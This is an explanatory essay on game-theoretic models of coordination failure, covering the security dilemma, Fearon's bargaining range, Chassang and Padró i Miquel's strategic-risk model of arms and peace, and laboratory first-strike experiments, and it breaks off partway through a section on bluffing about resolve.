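# Coordination failure between powerful agents: how growing capacity to harm changes conflict and cooperation, up to existential risk

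## What changes when agents can do each other more harm?

A coordination failure is an outcome that every agent involved ranks below another they could have reached together. For example, two neighbouring states might arm against each other for a decade and end up poorer and no safer. Or two companies might each drop a safety test for fear that the other will drop it first, even though both would prefer that neither dropped it. Political scientists and economists study such failures largely with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. The theory applies to any agents that prefer some outcomes to others and act on those preferences, including states, firms, armed groups and AI systems.

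How bad a coordination failure can get depends on the agents' capacity to harm, meaning how much damage each can do to others, including both damage aimed at a rival and damage that falls on everyone. The most severe harm is existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. A world dictatorship that nobody could ever remove might meet this definition, but a disaster that killed a billion people and left the survivors able to rebuild would not.

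Even in very simple models, a greater capacity to harm can either frighten agents into peace or tempt them to attack. The effect depends largely on who bears the damage. A single weapon can cause three kinds of damage. Some falls only on the rival, as when a missile hits an airfield. Some falls on the user, as when the wind carries poison gas back over the army that released it, or a war cuts off the attacker's own trade. And some falls on everyone, including bystanders, as it would if a contagious engineered pathogen spread or smoke from burning cities ruined harvests across the world.

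### One matrix, several games

Two players each choose between peace and attack without seeing the other's choice. A player who attacks a peaceful rival gets 5, the temptation payoff, and the rival gets 0. Each player gets 3 if both choose peace and 1 if both attack.

With these numbers, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If the rival stays peaceful, a player gets 5 by attacking and 3 by staying peaceful. If the rival attacks, the player gets 1 by attacking and 0 by staying peaceful. Attacking is better either way, so both players attack and get 1 each, although both would get 3 if neither attacked. Mutual attack is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing alone.

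Repeated play can sustain peace here. Suppose each player stays peaceful until the other attacks, and from then on always attacks. Breaking the peace earns 5 once and 1 in every later round, while keeping it earns 3 every round. Keeping it is at least as good whenever the chance of a further round is one half or more. But this assumes that the victim survives to retaliate. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) imagines two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but who both prefer living in peace to a gunfight. However long they expect to share the town, a strategy of reciprocating cannot protect them, because whoever is shot cannot retaliate. When one attack can remove a rival for good, repeated interaction does much less to protect peace.

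If war becomes ruinous and nothing else changes, mutual attack brings −10 instead of 1. Attacking a peaceful rival still brings more than staying peaceful, 5 compared with 3, but a player facing an attacker now does better to give way and get 0 than to fight and get −10. The game has become chicken, named after the contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. In two of its equilibria, one side attacks and the other gives way. In the third, each player attacks with probability one sixth, so both attack one time in 36. Only mutual attack is a coordination failure in the sense defined above, because a one-sided attack gives the attacker its best outcome. As Robert Jervis (1978) notes in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the drawback is that each side now has reason to convince the other that it will stand firm whatever happens.

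If the temptation in the starting numbers falls from 5 to 2, perhaps because conquered territory has become costly to hold, a player who faces a peaceful rival prefers peace, 3 against 2, while a player who faces an attacker still prefers to attack, 1 against 0. Mutual peace and mutual attack are both equilibria. This is a stag hunt, named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can trap a stag if they all hold their posts, while any one of them can run off after a rabbit and leave the rest with nothing. All the hunters would most like to catch the stag together, but Jervis explains that the hunt can still fail because a hunter may doubt that the others understand the situation, can control themselves at the sight of a rabbit, or trust everyone in the group. Voicing such a doubt gives everyone who hears it another reason to leave.

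The same amount of damage can lead from the prisoner's dilemma to quite different games, depending on where it falls. Let an attack do 3 points of damage. If all of it stays with the rival, both sides are worse off in a war and the game is still a prisoner's dilemma: attack remains the better choice against either move. If all of it rebounds on the attacker, peace becomes the better choice against either move. If it falls on everyone, and a second attack adds nothing to it, the result is a stag hunt. (If a second attack doubled the damage to everyone, peace would again be better whatever the rival did.)

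| Change to the starting payoffs | Temptation | Mutual peace | Mutual attack | Being attacked | Resulting game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Mutual attack becomes ruinous | 5 | 3 | −10 | 0 | Chicken |
| Temptation shrinks | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Stag hunt |
| 3 points of damage to the rival | 5 | 3 | −2 | −3 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 3 points of damage to the attacker | 2 | 3 | −2 | 0 | Peace is always better |
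| 3 points of damage to everyone | 2 | 3 | −2 | −3 | Stag hunt |
| Ruinous war, worst for the side that waits | 2 | 3 | −10 | −20 | Stag hunt in which attack is the safer bet |

### When attack is the safer bet

In the last row of the table, war is terrible for both sides and neither gains by attacking a peaceful rival. This situation can arise when we take the stag hunt with damage to everyone and add weapons that hit the rival very hard, but less hard if the rival fires at the same moment and destroys some of them on the ground. Each side then gets −10 if both attack, while a side that waits as the other attacks gets −20.

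Peace is still an equilibrium, because a player certain that the rival will stay peaceful gets 3 from peace and only 2 from attack. But if the player thinks the rival is equally likely to do either, peace is worth −8.5 on average and attack −4. Even at 90 per cent confidence that the rival will stay peaceful, attack is slightly better, at 0.8 against 0.7 for peace. Peace has the higher expected payoff only when confidence exceeds ten elevenths, or about 91 per cent.

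Two differences between payoffs produce that threshold. The predatory incentive is what an agent gains by attacking a rival that would have stayed peaceful, here 2 minus 3, or −1. The preemptive incentive is what an agent saves by attacking when the rival is about to attack, here −10 minus −20, or 10. When the predatory incentive is negative and the preemptive incentive positive, the confidence that peace requires is

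preemptive incentive ÷ (preemptive incentive − predatory incentive),

which gives 10/11 in this case. In the milder stag hunt, with payoffs of 2, 3, 1 and 0, the same formula gives one half.

Mutual attack is *risk-dominant* in the harsher game, a term from John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten. In a symmetric game with two choices, an equilibrium is risk-dominant if its action does better for a player who thinks the rival is equally likely to choose either one. Mutual peace is still the equilibrium that both players prefer, by 3 against −10, but attacking is the safer action for each. Whether attacking is safer depends on the size of the preemptive incentive relative to the loss from attacking a peaceful rival. Lowering both war payoffs by a further 100 would leave the required confidence at 10/11, because the formula does not include how bad war is overall.

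Each player's doubt can also increase the other's. Suppose each knows that the other will hold back only if it is at least 91 per cent sure of not being attacked. A player who suspects that the rival is only 80 per cent sure should expect an attack, and should therefore attack, although neither wants a war.

Fearon is sceptical that this mechanism starts wars by itself. If two states both prefer peace and each would attack only for fear of the other, he argues, they could talk, and it is far-fetched that they would fail to settle on the outcome both want. The payoffs above give some reason to doubt that talk is enough. A player who has decided to attack gets 2 if the rival stays peaceful and −10 if the rival attacks too, so it wants the rival to feel safe and would promise peace just as a peaceful player would. The promise alone therefore does not show the rival which kind of player it faces.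 Talk may still help if the rival knows enough about the speaker to believe the promise, or if the two sides can inspect each other's forces. Fearon's scepticism seems strongest for states with long experience of each other and time to talk, and weaker for a crisis in which minutes count.

### The security dilemma and second-strike capability

Agents can change the payoffs they face by trying to protect themselves. John Herz (1950), in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*, described groups that live side by side with no authority above them. Each fears attack by the others and gathers power to protect itself. The others then feel less safe and prepare for the worst, and the cycle repeats. Herz called this the security dilemma and regarded the confrontation between the two atomic-armed blocs of his day as its extreme form.

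Jervis later gave a narrower definition, that much of what a state does to make itself safer leaves other states less safe. Between the world wars, Britain needed a navy strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but such a navy could also raid other states' coasts, stop their trade and cut them off from their colonies. It posed this threat whether or not Britain wished Japan or Germany harm. In the matrix, the ships raised Britain's payoff from being attacked and lowered everyone else's.

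Planners can also overlook the peaceful outcome. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author considered what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did. He concluded in favour of building without considering the case in which neither did.

Jervis argues that the severity of the security dilemma depends on whether states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, and on whether attack or defence has the advantage. A state that buys recognisably defensive arms can protect itself without frightening others. Where attackers have the advantage, even a state that only wants to keep what it has comes under pressure to attack first. Jervis gives most weight to how much a state would lose if it were exploited, which is the lowest payoff in the stag hunt. A state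 that could survive a surprise attack can wait for clear evidence of hostile intent, while a more fragile one may have to act on the first ambiguous sign.

Nuclear weapons made large states fragile in this sense, and second-strike capability later removed part of that fragility. Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate after absorbing an attack, for instance with missiles in hardened silos or on submarines that the attacker cannot find. Suppose both sides have it in full, so that any attack leaves both at −10, no matter who fired first. The preemptive incentive is then zero. Peace is the better choice if there is any chance that the rival will stay peaceful, whereas the game with payoffs of −10 and −20 required 91 per cent confidence that it would. The threshold falls because firing first no longer reduces the attacker's losses, even if the weapons are just as destructive.

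This is why, in the late 1950s and early 1960s, some American defence analysts thought that both countries would gain if the Soviet Union hardened its missiles. More generally, Jervis argues that a state can make cooperation with a rival more likely by giving up some of its ability to harm that rival. But he adds that a better-protected rival is harder to coerce and may rely on that protection to commit hostile acts elsewhere.

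### The bargaining range

A matrix with two choices leaves out bargaining, which real rivals do constantly. *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* (1983) argues that the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are usually inadequate models of conflict between states, and calls for better models of how states enforce agreements when no authority stands over them. Fearon supplied a now-standard starting point for such models. He treats war as a costly lottery and asks which peaceful deals both sides would accept instead.

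Suppose two states, A and B, dispute a prize worth 1, such as a territory, that they can divide in any proportion. If they fight, A wins the whole prize with probability 0.6 and B wins it with probability 0.4. Each side also loses 0.1 from the war, whoever wins. Fighting is therefore worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to A and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to B. A will accept any share of at least 0.5. B will accept any share of at least 0.3, which leaves up to 0.7 for A, so any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 is at least as good for both sides as war. These splits make up the bargaining range.

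In general, if A wins with probability *p* and the costs of war are *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub>, the range runs from *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. Its width is the sum of the two costs, unless the limits of the prize cut it short. By not fighting, the two sides save these costs and can share the savings.

If the capacity to harm grows so that war costs each side 0.4, A will accept any share from 0.2 upwards. For B, fighting is now worth 0.4 − 0.4 = 0, so B would give up the whole prize rather than fight. The range now runs from 0.2 to 1, so its width has grown from 0.2 to 0.8. If war cost each side 0.6, both would accept any division rather than fight.

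The result depends on three assumptions. The first is that there is some true probability that A would win, and both sides know that there is one. The second is that neither side likes gambling for its own sake; a leader who preferred an even chance of all or nothing to a certain half could upset the conclusion. The third is that the prize can be divided. Fearon argues that even when two sides cannot split the prize itself, such as a throne, they can nearly always even out a deal by adding money or concessions on other matters. This assumption may still look the weakest of the three, since the Franco-Prussian War of 1870 grew out of a quarrel over who should be king of Spain. When states do not even out a deal in this way, Fearon thinks the obstacle usually lies in domestic politics and not in the thing in dispute.

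The model measures the damage from war relative to the value of the prize. A war that would do 10 units of damage to each side counts as 0.1 if the prize is worth 100 and 0.4 if it is worth 25. If weapons become four times as destructive and the prize also becomes four times as valuable, the bargaining range does not widen. Greater damage to a country also does not widen the range if the person who decides on war would not suffer from it. Fearon sets aside the case of leaders who enjoy the benefits of war while soldiers and citizens suffer the harm, though he considers it very important in practice.

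States with strong reasons to avoid war have still fought, and have at times come close to nuclear war. This is puzzling because, subject to the qualifications above, states that could ruin each other should find peace easier than states that could do each other only minor harm. More destructive weapons make war worse for both sides, which widens the range of deals they would accept instead and should make a deal easier to reach.

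Fearon argues that only two mechanisms explain how rational states can miss a deal that both would prefer. The first is private information. Each side knows more about its own strength and resolve than the other does, and has a motive to misrepresent them to get better terms. The second is a commitment problem, in which a deal good for both sides fails because one side will later gain by breaking it. Raising the costs of war does not by itself remove either obstacle. In the example with costs of 0.4, peace is possible whether A gets a fifth of the prize or all of it, so both sides still have a lot to gain by bluffing, and no court exists to enforce the split they agree on.

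## Does more destructive power on both sides make peace safer?

When two rivals become more destructive together, neither gains an edge, and each has more to fear from a fight. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) therefore argue in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* that mutual gains in destructive power will often cancel out through deterrence. They raise the point because research meant to make AI systems better at cooperating may also make them better at coercion. They compare this to two chess players who both train, which shifts the balance between them little. In their view, nuclear weapons have not brought the world more destruction, because the leaders who hold them have become much less aggressive towards each other. They think the argument works best for coercion that only moves wealth from one agent to another.

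The comparison with chess leaves out that a war does more damage when both sides are heavily armed, whereas losing a game is no worse when both players are strong. Greater destructive power on both sides therefore raises the expected damage from war unless war becomes proportionally less likely. If a war would do a hundred times as much damage, it has to be at least a hundred times less likely to keep expected damage from rising.

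Some weapons seem to have made war more likely. In *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk*, the economists Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2008) start from the widely held views that nuclear weapons helped to prevent direct fighting in the Cold War and that the spread of semi-automatic weapons has fuelled civil wars in Africa. Their model shows how both could be true. They later published the paper in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* with the same main results (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2010).

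### Temptation and fear in one model

In every round, two groups choose between peace and attack without seeing each other's choice. If both stay peaceful, each gets a benefit *b* and they play another round. Once either attacks, peace is over for good, and each side gets a single payoff that sums up the whole conflict that follows:

- *F* for a side that strikes first, against a peaceful rival
- *W* for each side if both attack at once
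- *S* for a side that suffers a surprise attack

The model assumes a first-strike advantage, with *F* > *W* > *S*. Players also care less about later rounds, so a payoff of 1 in the next round is worth *d* now, where the discount factor *d* is between 0 and 1. Permanent peace is then worth *b* + *db* + *d*²*b* + … = *b*/(1 − *d*). If *d* is 0.9 and *b* is 1.5, it is worth 15.

Suppose first that information is complete. Both sides know exactly what peace is worth, and each knows that the other knows it. A player who expects the rival to stay peaceful compares *F* with *b*/(1 − *d*), so peace can last if

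*b* ≥ (1 − *d*)*F*.

Only the predatory incentive matters here, which in this model is *F* − *b*/(1 − *d*). *W* and *S* don't affect it because nobody in a peaceful equilibrium expects an attack. Mutual attack is also an equilibrium, since a player who expects an attack prefers *W* to *S*. Meeting the condition therefore makes peace possible but does not guarantee it.

Strategic risk is uncertainty about what the other side will do, and it is present even when both prefer peace. Consider a player who thinks the rival equally likely to attack or hold back. Peace brings the average of *b*/(1 − *d*) and *S*, while attack brings the average of *F* and *W*. Peace is better if

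*b* > (1 − *d*)(*F* + *W* − *S*).

The condition now includes the preemptive incentive, *W* − *S*. This condition is the test for risk dominance from the stag hunt, applied to a peace that continues indefinitely. Because *W* exceeds *S*, it always requires a larger benefit from peace than the condition under complete information does.

### Why fear counts even when information is almost perfect

Chassang and Padró i Miquel show that very small differences in what the two sides see lead a player to treat the rival's choice as a coin toss, so they do not need to assume it.

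In their model, the benefit of peace varies from round to round, and each side observes the current benefit with a small private error. In a few rounds the benefit is so low that attacking is better whatever the rival does. To see how these rare rounds affect all the others, suppose the weapons make *F* 11, *W* 5 and *S* −1, and the usual benefit is still 1.5. If peace lasts beyond the current round, the future is worth 0.9 × 15 = 13.5. A player certain that the rival will stay peaceful still prefers to attack if the current benefit is below −2.5, because that benefit plus 13.5 is then less than *F*.

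A player who reads exactly −2.5 knows that the rival's reading is about equally likely to be higher or lower, and that a rival with a lower reading will attack. Peace is therefore worth (11 − 1)/2 = 5 on average and attacking is worth (11 + 5)/2 = 8, so this player attacks, as does a player with a slightly higher reading. The rival can work this out and will raise its own cut-off, which gives the first player a reason to raise its cut-off again. The process stops only at 3.5, where peace is worth (3.5 + 13.5 − 1)/2 = 8, the same as attacking. The usual benefit is well below 3.5, so both sides attack in an ordinary round, although both know almost exactly what peace is worth and would prefer it.

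More accurate readings make each step of the process smaller but do not change where it ends, because a player whose reading is at the cut-off still cannot tell which side of it the rival's reading is on. Chassang and Padró i Miquel prove that as the errors shrink towards zero and the benefit settles at a constant *b*, peace survives only if the stricter condition above is met.

A shared reading would help if both sides knew it was shared, because neither would have to guess what the other had seen. The result therefore depends on the information being private as well as slightly wrong. It also assumes that each side reasons through many steps about the other's reasoning, which few leaders or armed groups will do. A rougher version, in which each side's doubt adds to the other's, may be enough in practice.

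### Three arsenals

Chassang and Padró i Miquel assume that when both sides add the same amount of weaponry, conflict becomes worse for everyone, so *F*, *W* and *S* all fall. Under complete information, a lower *F* always makes peace easier to keep, which is the familiar argument for deterrence. Under strategic risk, peace depends on *F* + *W* − *S*, so more weapons make it harder to keep if *S* falls by more than *F* and *W* combined.

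The invented payoffs below show both effects, with *d* at 0.9. The last column assumes permanent peace is worth 15 and uses the stag hunt formula to show how confident a player must be that the rival will stay peaceful before peace becomes the better choice.

| Arsenals | *F* | *W* | *S* | Benefit peace needs, complete information | Benefit peace needs, strategic risk | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
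| Few weapons | 12 | 8 | 6 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 40% |
| Intermediate weapons | 11 | 5 | −1 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 60% |
| Overwhelming weapons | −19 | −20 | −21 | −1.9 | −1.8 | 3% |

With few weapons, a peace worth 1.5 a round passes both tests. Intermediate weapons reduce the temptation to attack, since *F* falls from 12 to 11, and under complete information they make peace slightly more secure. But the payoff from suffering a surprise attack falls by 7, while *W* falls by only 3. This raises the benefit that peace needs under strategic risk to 1.7, so a peace worth 1.5 breaks down from fear alone. Overwhelming weapons make peace secure again because all three outcomes of conflict are almost equally terrible, so striking first gains little. The negative numbers mean that both sides would keep the peace even if it gave each of them a payoff as low as −1.8 a round.

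Chassang and Padró i Miquel add a simple model of fighting to explain how such a pattern might arise. The groups compete for a prize, and each side's chance of winning depends on its share of the weapons. The damage each side suffers depends on how many weapons its rival can use. A surprise attack multiplies the attacker's effective weapons and reduces the victim's.

If both sides arm equally, their chances of winning do not change, so the extra weapons affect peace only through the damage they can do. They destabilise peace most when they greatly increase the damage from a surprise attack but barely change the damage the victim's weakened forces can do in return. This can happen when damage rises slowly with the first weapons, then steeply, then levels off. A hypothetical example is a tribal society with traditional weapons that acquires machine guns. Where damage rises steeply, a little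 more firepower can make a surprise attack devastating while the victim's retaliation remains bearable.

Chassang and Padró i Miquel's model shows that guns could destabilise a peace that nuclear weapons would strengthen, and under what conditions. They do not estimate the curve for any real weapon or show that guns caused any particular civil war.

### What the case for overwhelming weapons assumes

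One of the model's main results is that peace is easiest to sustain when both arsenals are extremely large. This requires the gain from attacking at the same time as the rival, instead of waiting to be hit, to be smallest when arsenals are largest. That gain disappears if both sides would be completely destroyed whoever fires first. In the account of fighting just described, the result holds as long as damage has an upper limit. Chassang and Padró i Miquel justify the limit by noting that the number of bombs used hardly matters in a complete nuclear holocaust.

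The reversal depends on the limit to damage. Suppose instead that each effective weapon always adds one unit of damage, and that surprise doubles the attacker's effective weapons and halves the victim's. Each extra weapon on both sides then lowers *F* by 0.5, *W* by 1 and *S* by 2. The sum *F* + *W* − *S* rises by 0.5 every time, so each addition makes the peace more fragile and the effect never reverses. An upper limit seems reasonable if the worst outcome is extinction, but two sides could spend a long time at levels where damage is still rising steeply before they came near it.

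A technology could also restore the first-strike advantage after both sides have acquired overwhelming weapons. For example, new sensors might find missiles that used to be safe, so that whoever fires first destroys most of the rival's arsenal on the ground. A side that suffers a surprise attack still ends up at −21. A simultaneous exchange now brings −2, because each side destroys many of the other's missiles, and a successful first strike brings 0. Nobody is tempted to attack a peaceful rival, since permanent peace is worth 15. But *F* + *W* − *S* is now 19, so under strategic risk peace needs a benefit of 1.9 a round, and it brings only 1.5. Peace therefore fails, even though the weapons can do no more harm to a victim than before and war has become less destructive for everyone else.

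Defences can also weaken retaliation. In a companion paper, *Defensive Weapons and Defensive Alliances*, Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2008) study what happens when only one of two equal countries acquires something like a missile shield. The shield makes its owner less afraid of a surprise attack, which helps peace, but it also protects the owner from retaliation, which makes attacking more tempting. The reduction in fear concerns only the opening round of a war, while the protection from retaliation lasts for all the rounds that follow, so patient countries give the protection more weight.

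Suppose a shield saves its owner 0.1 in each round of open war and cuts an attacker's gain from a surprise attack by 0.1. With the intermediate payoffs, the shield helps peace only if it also saves its owner more than about 0.9 in the round when a surprise attack comes. This requirement grows without limit as players become more patient. Chassang and Padró i Miquel accept that some shields might meet it, but think the requirement considerably weakens the case for defences.

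Even when its assumptions hold, the result about large arsenals shows only that very large ones give peace its best chance, which may still be poor if peace is worth little to one side. The model also leaves out accidental wars and challenges by a side that expects its rival to back down. With either few weapons or overwhelming ones, neither greed nor fear gives either side reason to break a peace worth 1.5 a round. But in an accidental war, each side loses 7 with few weapons (the difference between 15 and 8) and 35 with overwhelming ones. Overwhelming arsenals therefore reduce expected harm only if they make war of every kind, including accidental war, less than a fifth as likely as with few weapons.

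### When one side is much stronger

Under complete information, inequality makes peace harder to sustain. The stronger side gains more from attacking, so whether peace can last depends only on how tempted that side is. Under strategic risk, however, inequality can also reduce fear on both sides. A much stronger side knows it will do well whoever moves first, while a preemptive strike would gain a much weaker side almost nothing, because it knows it will do badly either way.

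For unequal players, peace must be worth more to each side than attacking a peaceful rival, and the product of these two margins must exceed the product of the two sides' preemptive incentives. The incentives are multiplied because the more either side has to gain from preempting, the more reason the other has to fear an attack.

With the intermediate weapons, each side loses 4 by attacking a peaceful rival and saves 6 by preempting an attack. Peace fails because the product of the losses, 16, is smaller than the product of the savings, 36. If the sides are instead very unequal, the stronger one might have payoffs of 14, 12 and 10 for *F*, *W* and *S*, and the weaker one −9, −10 and −10.5. The stronger side then loses 1 by attacking a peaceful rival and the weaker side loses 24, so the product is 24. They save 2 and 0.5 by preempting an attack, so the product is 1. Peace now holds, although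 the stronger side is close to being tempted to attack.

If the weaker side gave up most of its remaining weapons, the stronger side's payoff from striking first might rise from 14 to 16. Peace is worth only 15, so the stronger side would then attack even if it did not fear being attacked. Chassang and Padró i Miquel therefore reject the idea that one side should hold all the weapons. The weaker side must keep enough to do serious damage after a surprise attack. They suggest that trying to make two hostile groups equally strong may be misguided, and that what they call "restrained superiority" may be the most peaceful arrangement.

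The model's assumptions make this advice hard to apply. In the model, peace benefits both sides equally, so the stronger side cannot use its superiority to demand more. In practice it probably would, giving the weaker side a reason to arm. Arsenals are also fixed in the model, which leaves out the danger that the balance may shift. The result is most convincing when the inequality between two rivals is large and stable and the stronger one wants little from the weaker.

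### Outside intervention

Outsiders can change these incentives by promising to stop a war. If they could stop it before the first blow had any effect, nobody would gain by attacking, but peacekeepers usually arrive later. Under complete information, a promise of late intervention is worse than no promise, because the prospect of a long and painful war deters attackers, and intervention would shorten the war.

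Fear can reverse this conclusion. We can split the intermediate payoffs into rounds. A side that strikes first gets 2.9 in the opening round and 0.9 in each later one. In a simultaneous war, each side gets 0.5 a round. The victim of a surprise attack loses 0.1 a round for as long as the war lasts. With a discount factor of 0.9, these payoffs add up to 11, 5 and −1, as before.

Suppose that an outside power will stop the war after one round and impose a settlement worth 1.2 a round to each side. The benefit needed to sustain peace under complete information rises from 1.1 to 1.37 a round, because attackers no longer have to endure a long war. Under strategic risk it falls from 1.7 to 1.43, because being caught by surprise is less harmful. A peace worth 1.5 a round now meets both requirements. It still does if the outside power intervenes after three rounds, but if it intervenes after four,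 the requirement under strategic risk is just over 1.5, so a peace worth 1.5 is no longer enough.

The effect of late intervention depends on how the war would develop. If the victim loses 5.5 in the opening round but then recovers and fights on equal terms, the totals can be the same, with the first striker getting 6.5 in the opening round and everyone getting 0.5 in each later round. Stopping this war after one round raises the requirement under strategic risk from 1.7 to 2.33, because the attacker keeps the gains from surprise and escapes retaliation. Late intervention is therefore most useful where a surprise attack leaves the victim at a lasting disadvantage, and most harmful where victims can hit back effectively.

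A defensive alliance avoids part of this problem if the ally helps its partner only after an unprovoked attack. In the companion paper, Chassang and Padró i Miquel show that such an alliance makes the partner less afraid without making it more tempted to attack. They give NATO as an example. This works only if the ally can tell who attacked first. If it cannot, and helps its partner in any war, the alliance has the same drawback as a missile shield.

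### Striking out of fear in the laboratory

In the model, fear can break a peace between players who calculate perfectly. Experiments that remove every material reason to attack can test whether real people attack out of fear. In *Trust on the brink of Armageddon* (Abbink and de Haan, 2014), pairs of players accumulated earnings over many rounds. In any round, a player could "deactivate" the other, who then lost all earnings, faced much lower future payoffs and could no longer strike back. Striking brought no material gain, so players who cared only about money, and trusted each other to care only about money, would not have struck. But fear led up to 80 per cent of subjects to strike, according to the description of the experiment in *Arms Races and Conflict* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2019).

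Abbink and de Haan ran four versions of the game to separate spite, fear of spite and trust. They found no pure spite, but a strong fear of it. Mutual trust considerably reduced hostility. The players seem to have misjudged each other's motives, but expecting a strike is reasonable when many people strike out of fear.

Other researchers found the same pattern in a single encounter. Simunovic, in *The Preemptive Strike Game*, showed pairs of strangers a red button. If neither pressed it before time ran out, both received the highest possible payoff. Pressing it reduced a player's own payoff, but it reduced the other player's more and stopped them from pressing the button. A significant share of players pressed it anyway. Simunovic also divided some players into arbitrary groups and found that they attacked members of their own group as often as outsiders. *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced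 Aggression* (2017), which used the same kind of game with 176 participants, confirmed that people attacked out of fear, not spite, and again found no effect of group membership.

Abbink, Dong and Huang then added an arms race. They recruited 228 students at Monash University in Australia and matched them in fixed pairs for 13 rounds. In each of the first 12 rounds, a player earned between AU$1.70 and AU$3.40 from a lottery and could buy one "rocket" for AU$1. In any round, a player could also pay AU$1.50 to strike.

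A strike destroyed whichever player had fewer rockets, or both players if they had the same number. A destroyed player lost all the lottery money earned so far, received only a tenth of later winnings and could no longer strike. Since striking cost money and brought none, players who cared only about money and expected the same of each other would have bought no rockets and never struck.

The researchers compared this baseline with three variations. In one, players could not see their rival's rockets. In another, one player started with half a rocket, so the two could never be equal. The third kept this head start but also let the pair bargain each round over how to divide AU$7. If they did not agree, each player received their lottery winnings instead.

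| Version | Pairs | Pairs with a strike | Average spent on rockets per player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 29 | 13 (45%) | AU$7.22 |
| Hidden arsenals | 29 | 3 (10%) | AU$7.60 |
| Half-rocket head start | 30 | 21 (70%) | AU$2.43 |
| Head start and trade | 26 | 7 (27%) | AU$3.27 |

In the baseline, 12 pairs stayed level by buying a rocket in every round, and none of them fought. This cost each player AU$12, while the average participant took home AU$31.50. Both players would have been better off if neither had bought any rockets, so even these peaceful pairs suffered a coordination failure. In the other 17 pairs, one player got ahead at some point. Nine of these leaders struck as soon as they had a one-rocket lead, and in four other pairs a player struck later.

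After the game, 82 per cent of the rocket buyers in the baseline and hidden versions said they had wanted insurance or security against a strike. Fewer than 5 per cent said they had wanted to strike the other player. These motives are self-reported, but they fit what Abbink and de Haan had found.

Hiding the arsenals made strikes much rarer. In 16 of the hidden pairs, one player had more rockets at some point but never used the advantage, because they could not know they had it. Each of the three strikes that did occur destroyed both players, and one attacker later admitted that the strike was a mistake. Players still bought about as many rockets as in the baseline, so secrecy did not end the arms race.

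The hidden version of the experiment captures one benefit of secrecy, because an attacker cannot be sure of getting away with an attack. But the players had nothing to bargain over, so the experiment leaves out the main danger of secrecy in Fearon's account of war, which is that private information can keep rivals from reaching a deal. The experiment is therefore not enough to conclude that states should hide their strength.

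### Does inequality help or hurt?

The 70 per cent strike rate among unequal pairs can be reconciled with Chassang and Padró i Miquel's argument that inequality can help peace, because in 15 of the 21 strikes the players were only half a rocket apart. A player who was behind by that much could buy one rocket and be ahead in the next round, so the leader had good reason to worry. Of the nine pairs that stayed at peace, seven kept a gap of at least one and a half rockets. With a gap that wide, a single purchase could not put the other player ahead, and the leader could wait to see whether that player was arming.

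This fits the model, in which large inequality removes the reason for preemption on both sides. The evidence is weak, though, because it comes from only seven pairs and the researchers did not assign the gaps. Trusting or passive players may have been both less likely to strike and more willing to let a gap open. The experiment also could not test the danger, in the model, of leaving the weaker side defenceless. The weaker player in this game could not retaliate, but the stronger one had nothing to gain by attacking except safety.

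The better record of equal pairs does not show that equality is safe in general, either. In this game, any strike between equals destroyed both players, so equality came with a perfect second-strike capability. Equal rivals in the model can still gain by attacking first. The baseline therefore seems to show the value of assured retaliation more than that of equality itself. Research on real states is also inconclusive. Abbink and colleagues cite studies in which two nuclear-armed states were less likely to go to war than a pair with only one nuclear power, and a 2015 study by Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller that points the other way.

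Trade reduced strikes from 70 to 27 per cent, although players spent a similar amount on rockets either way. In the model, trade raises the benefit of peace, so players lose more by breaking it. Trade may also build trust. Nearly all of the 19 peaceful trading pairs reached an agreement every time, usually an equal split, and eight of them stayed at peace even though they were only half a rocket apart in almost every round. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the money from trade from that of trust.

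### What students playing for small sums cannot show

The first-strike experiments do not test the claim that overwhelming weapons make peace safer than intermediate ones, because none of them varied how destructive a strike was. *Arms Races and Conflict* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, *The Economic Journal*, 2021) varied visibility, balance and trade but kept the damage to a victim constant.

*The Costs of Conflict* reports a more relevant experiment, which supports deterrence. Subjects repeatedly chose how much to invest in arms and then whether to cooperate or fight. Cooperation was nearly a third higher when more arms made fighting more destructive than when arms did not affect the destruction. This agrees with the half of the model in which more destructive conflict reduces temptation. The experiment does not show what happens when better weapons also make waiting more dangerous.

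The low stakes could bias the results in either direction. Abbink and colleagues acknowledge that wiping out another student's earnings is cruel by laboratory standards but nothing like annihilating a country. A leader might be far less willing to strike than a student, because the strike would kill millions of people rather than wipe out an evening's pay. But a leader responsible for millions of lives also has far more to fear from waiting. The students played anonymously and could not talk to each other, whereas governments have advisers, intelligence services and years of experience with their rivals.

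Small samples are also a problem when a single failure could be catastrophic. If none of 30 pairs had struck, the true strike rate could still have been nearly 10 per cent. Researchers can show in a laboratory that hidden arsenals or trade make attacks much rarer, but they would need thousands of pairs to show that a strike happens less than once in a thousand games, and even that rate could be far too high for rivals able to destroy each other.

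## Why would agents facing ruin still push each other to the brink?

Rivals who attack out of fear would rather be left alone. But rivals can also come close to war when neither expects an attack, because each believes the other will give way first. If war would ruin both, each has more reason to yield, and so more reason to hope the other will.

### Bluffing about resolve

Fearon uses a model to show how private information can lead to war. One state, A, seizes part of a disputed prize, and the other, B, either accepts this or fights. Suppose, as before, that the prize is worth 1 and A would win a war with probability 0.6. War would cost A 0.05, but A does not know what it would cost B. There is a 60 per cent chance that B is reluctant to fight, with a cost of 0.15, and would let A take up to 0.75. Otherwise B is resolute, with a cost of 0.05, and would let A take only up to 0.65.

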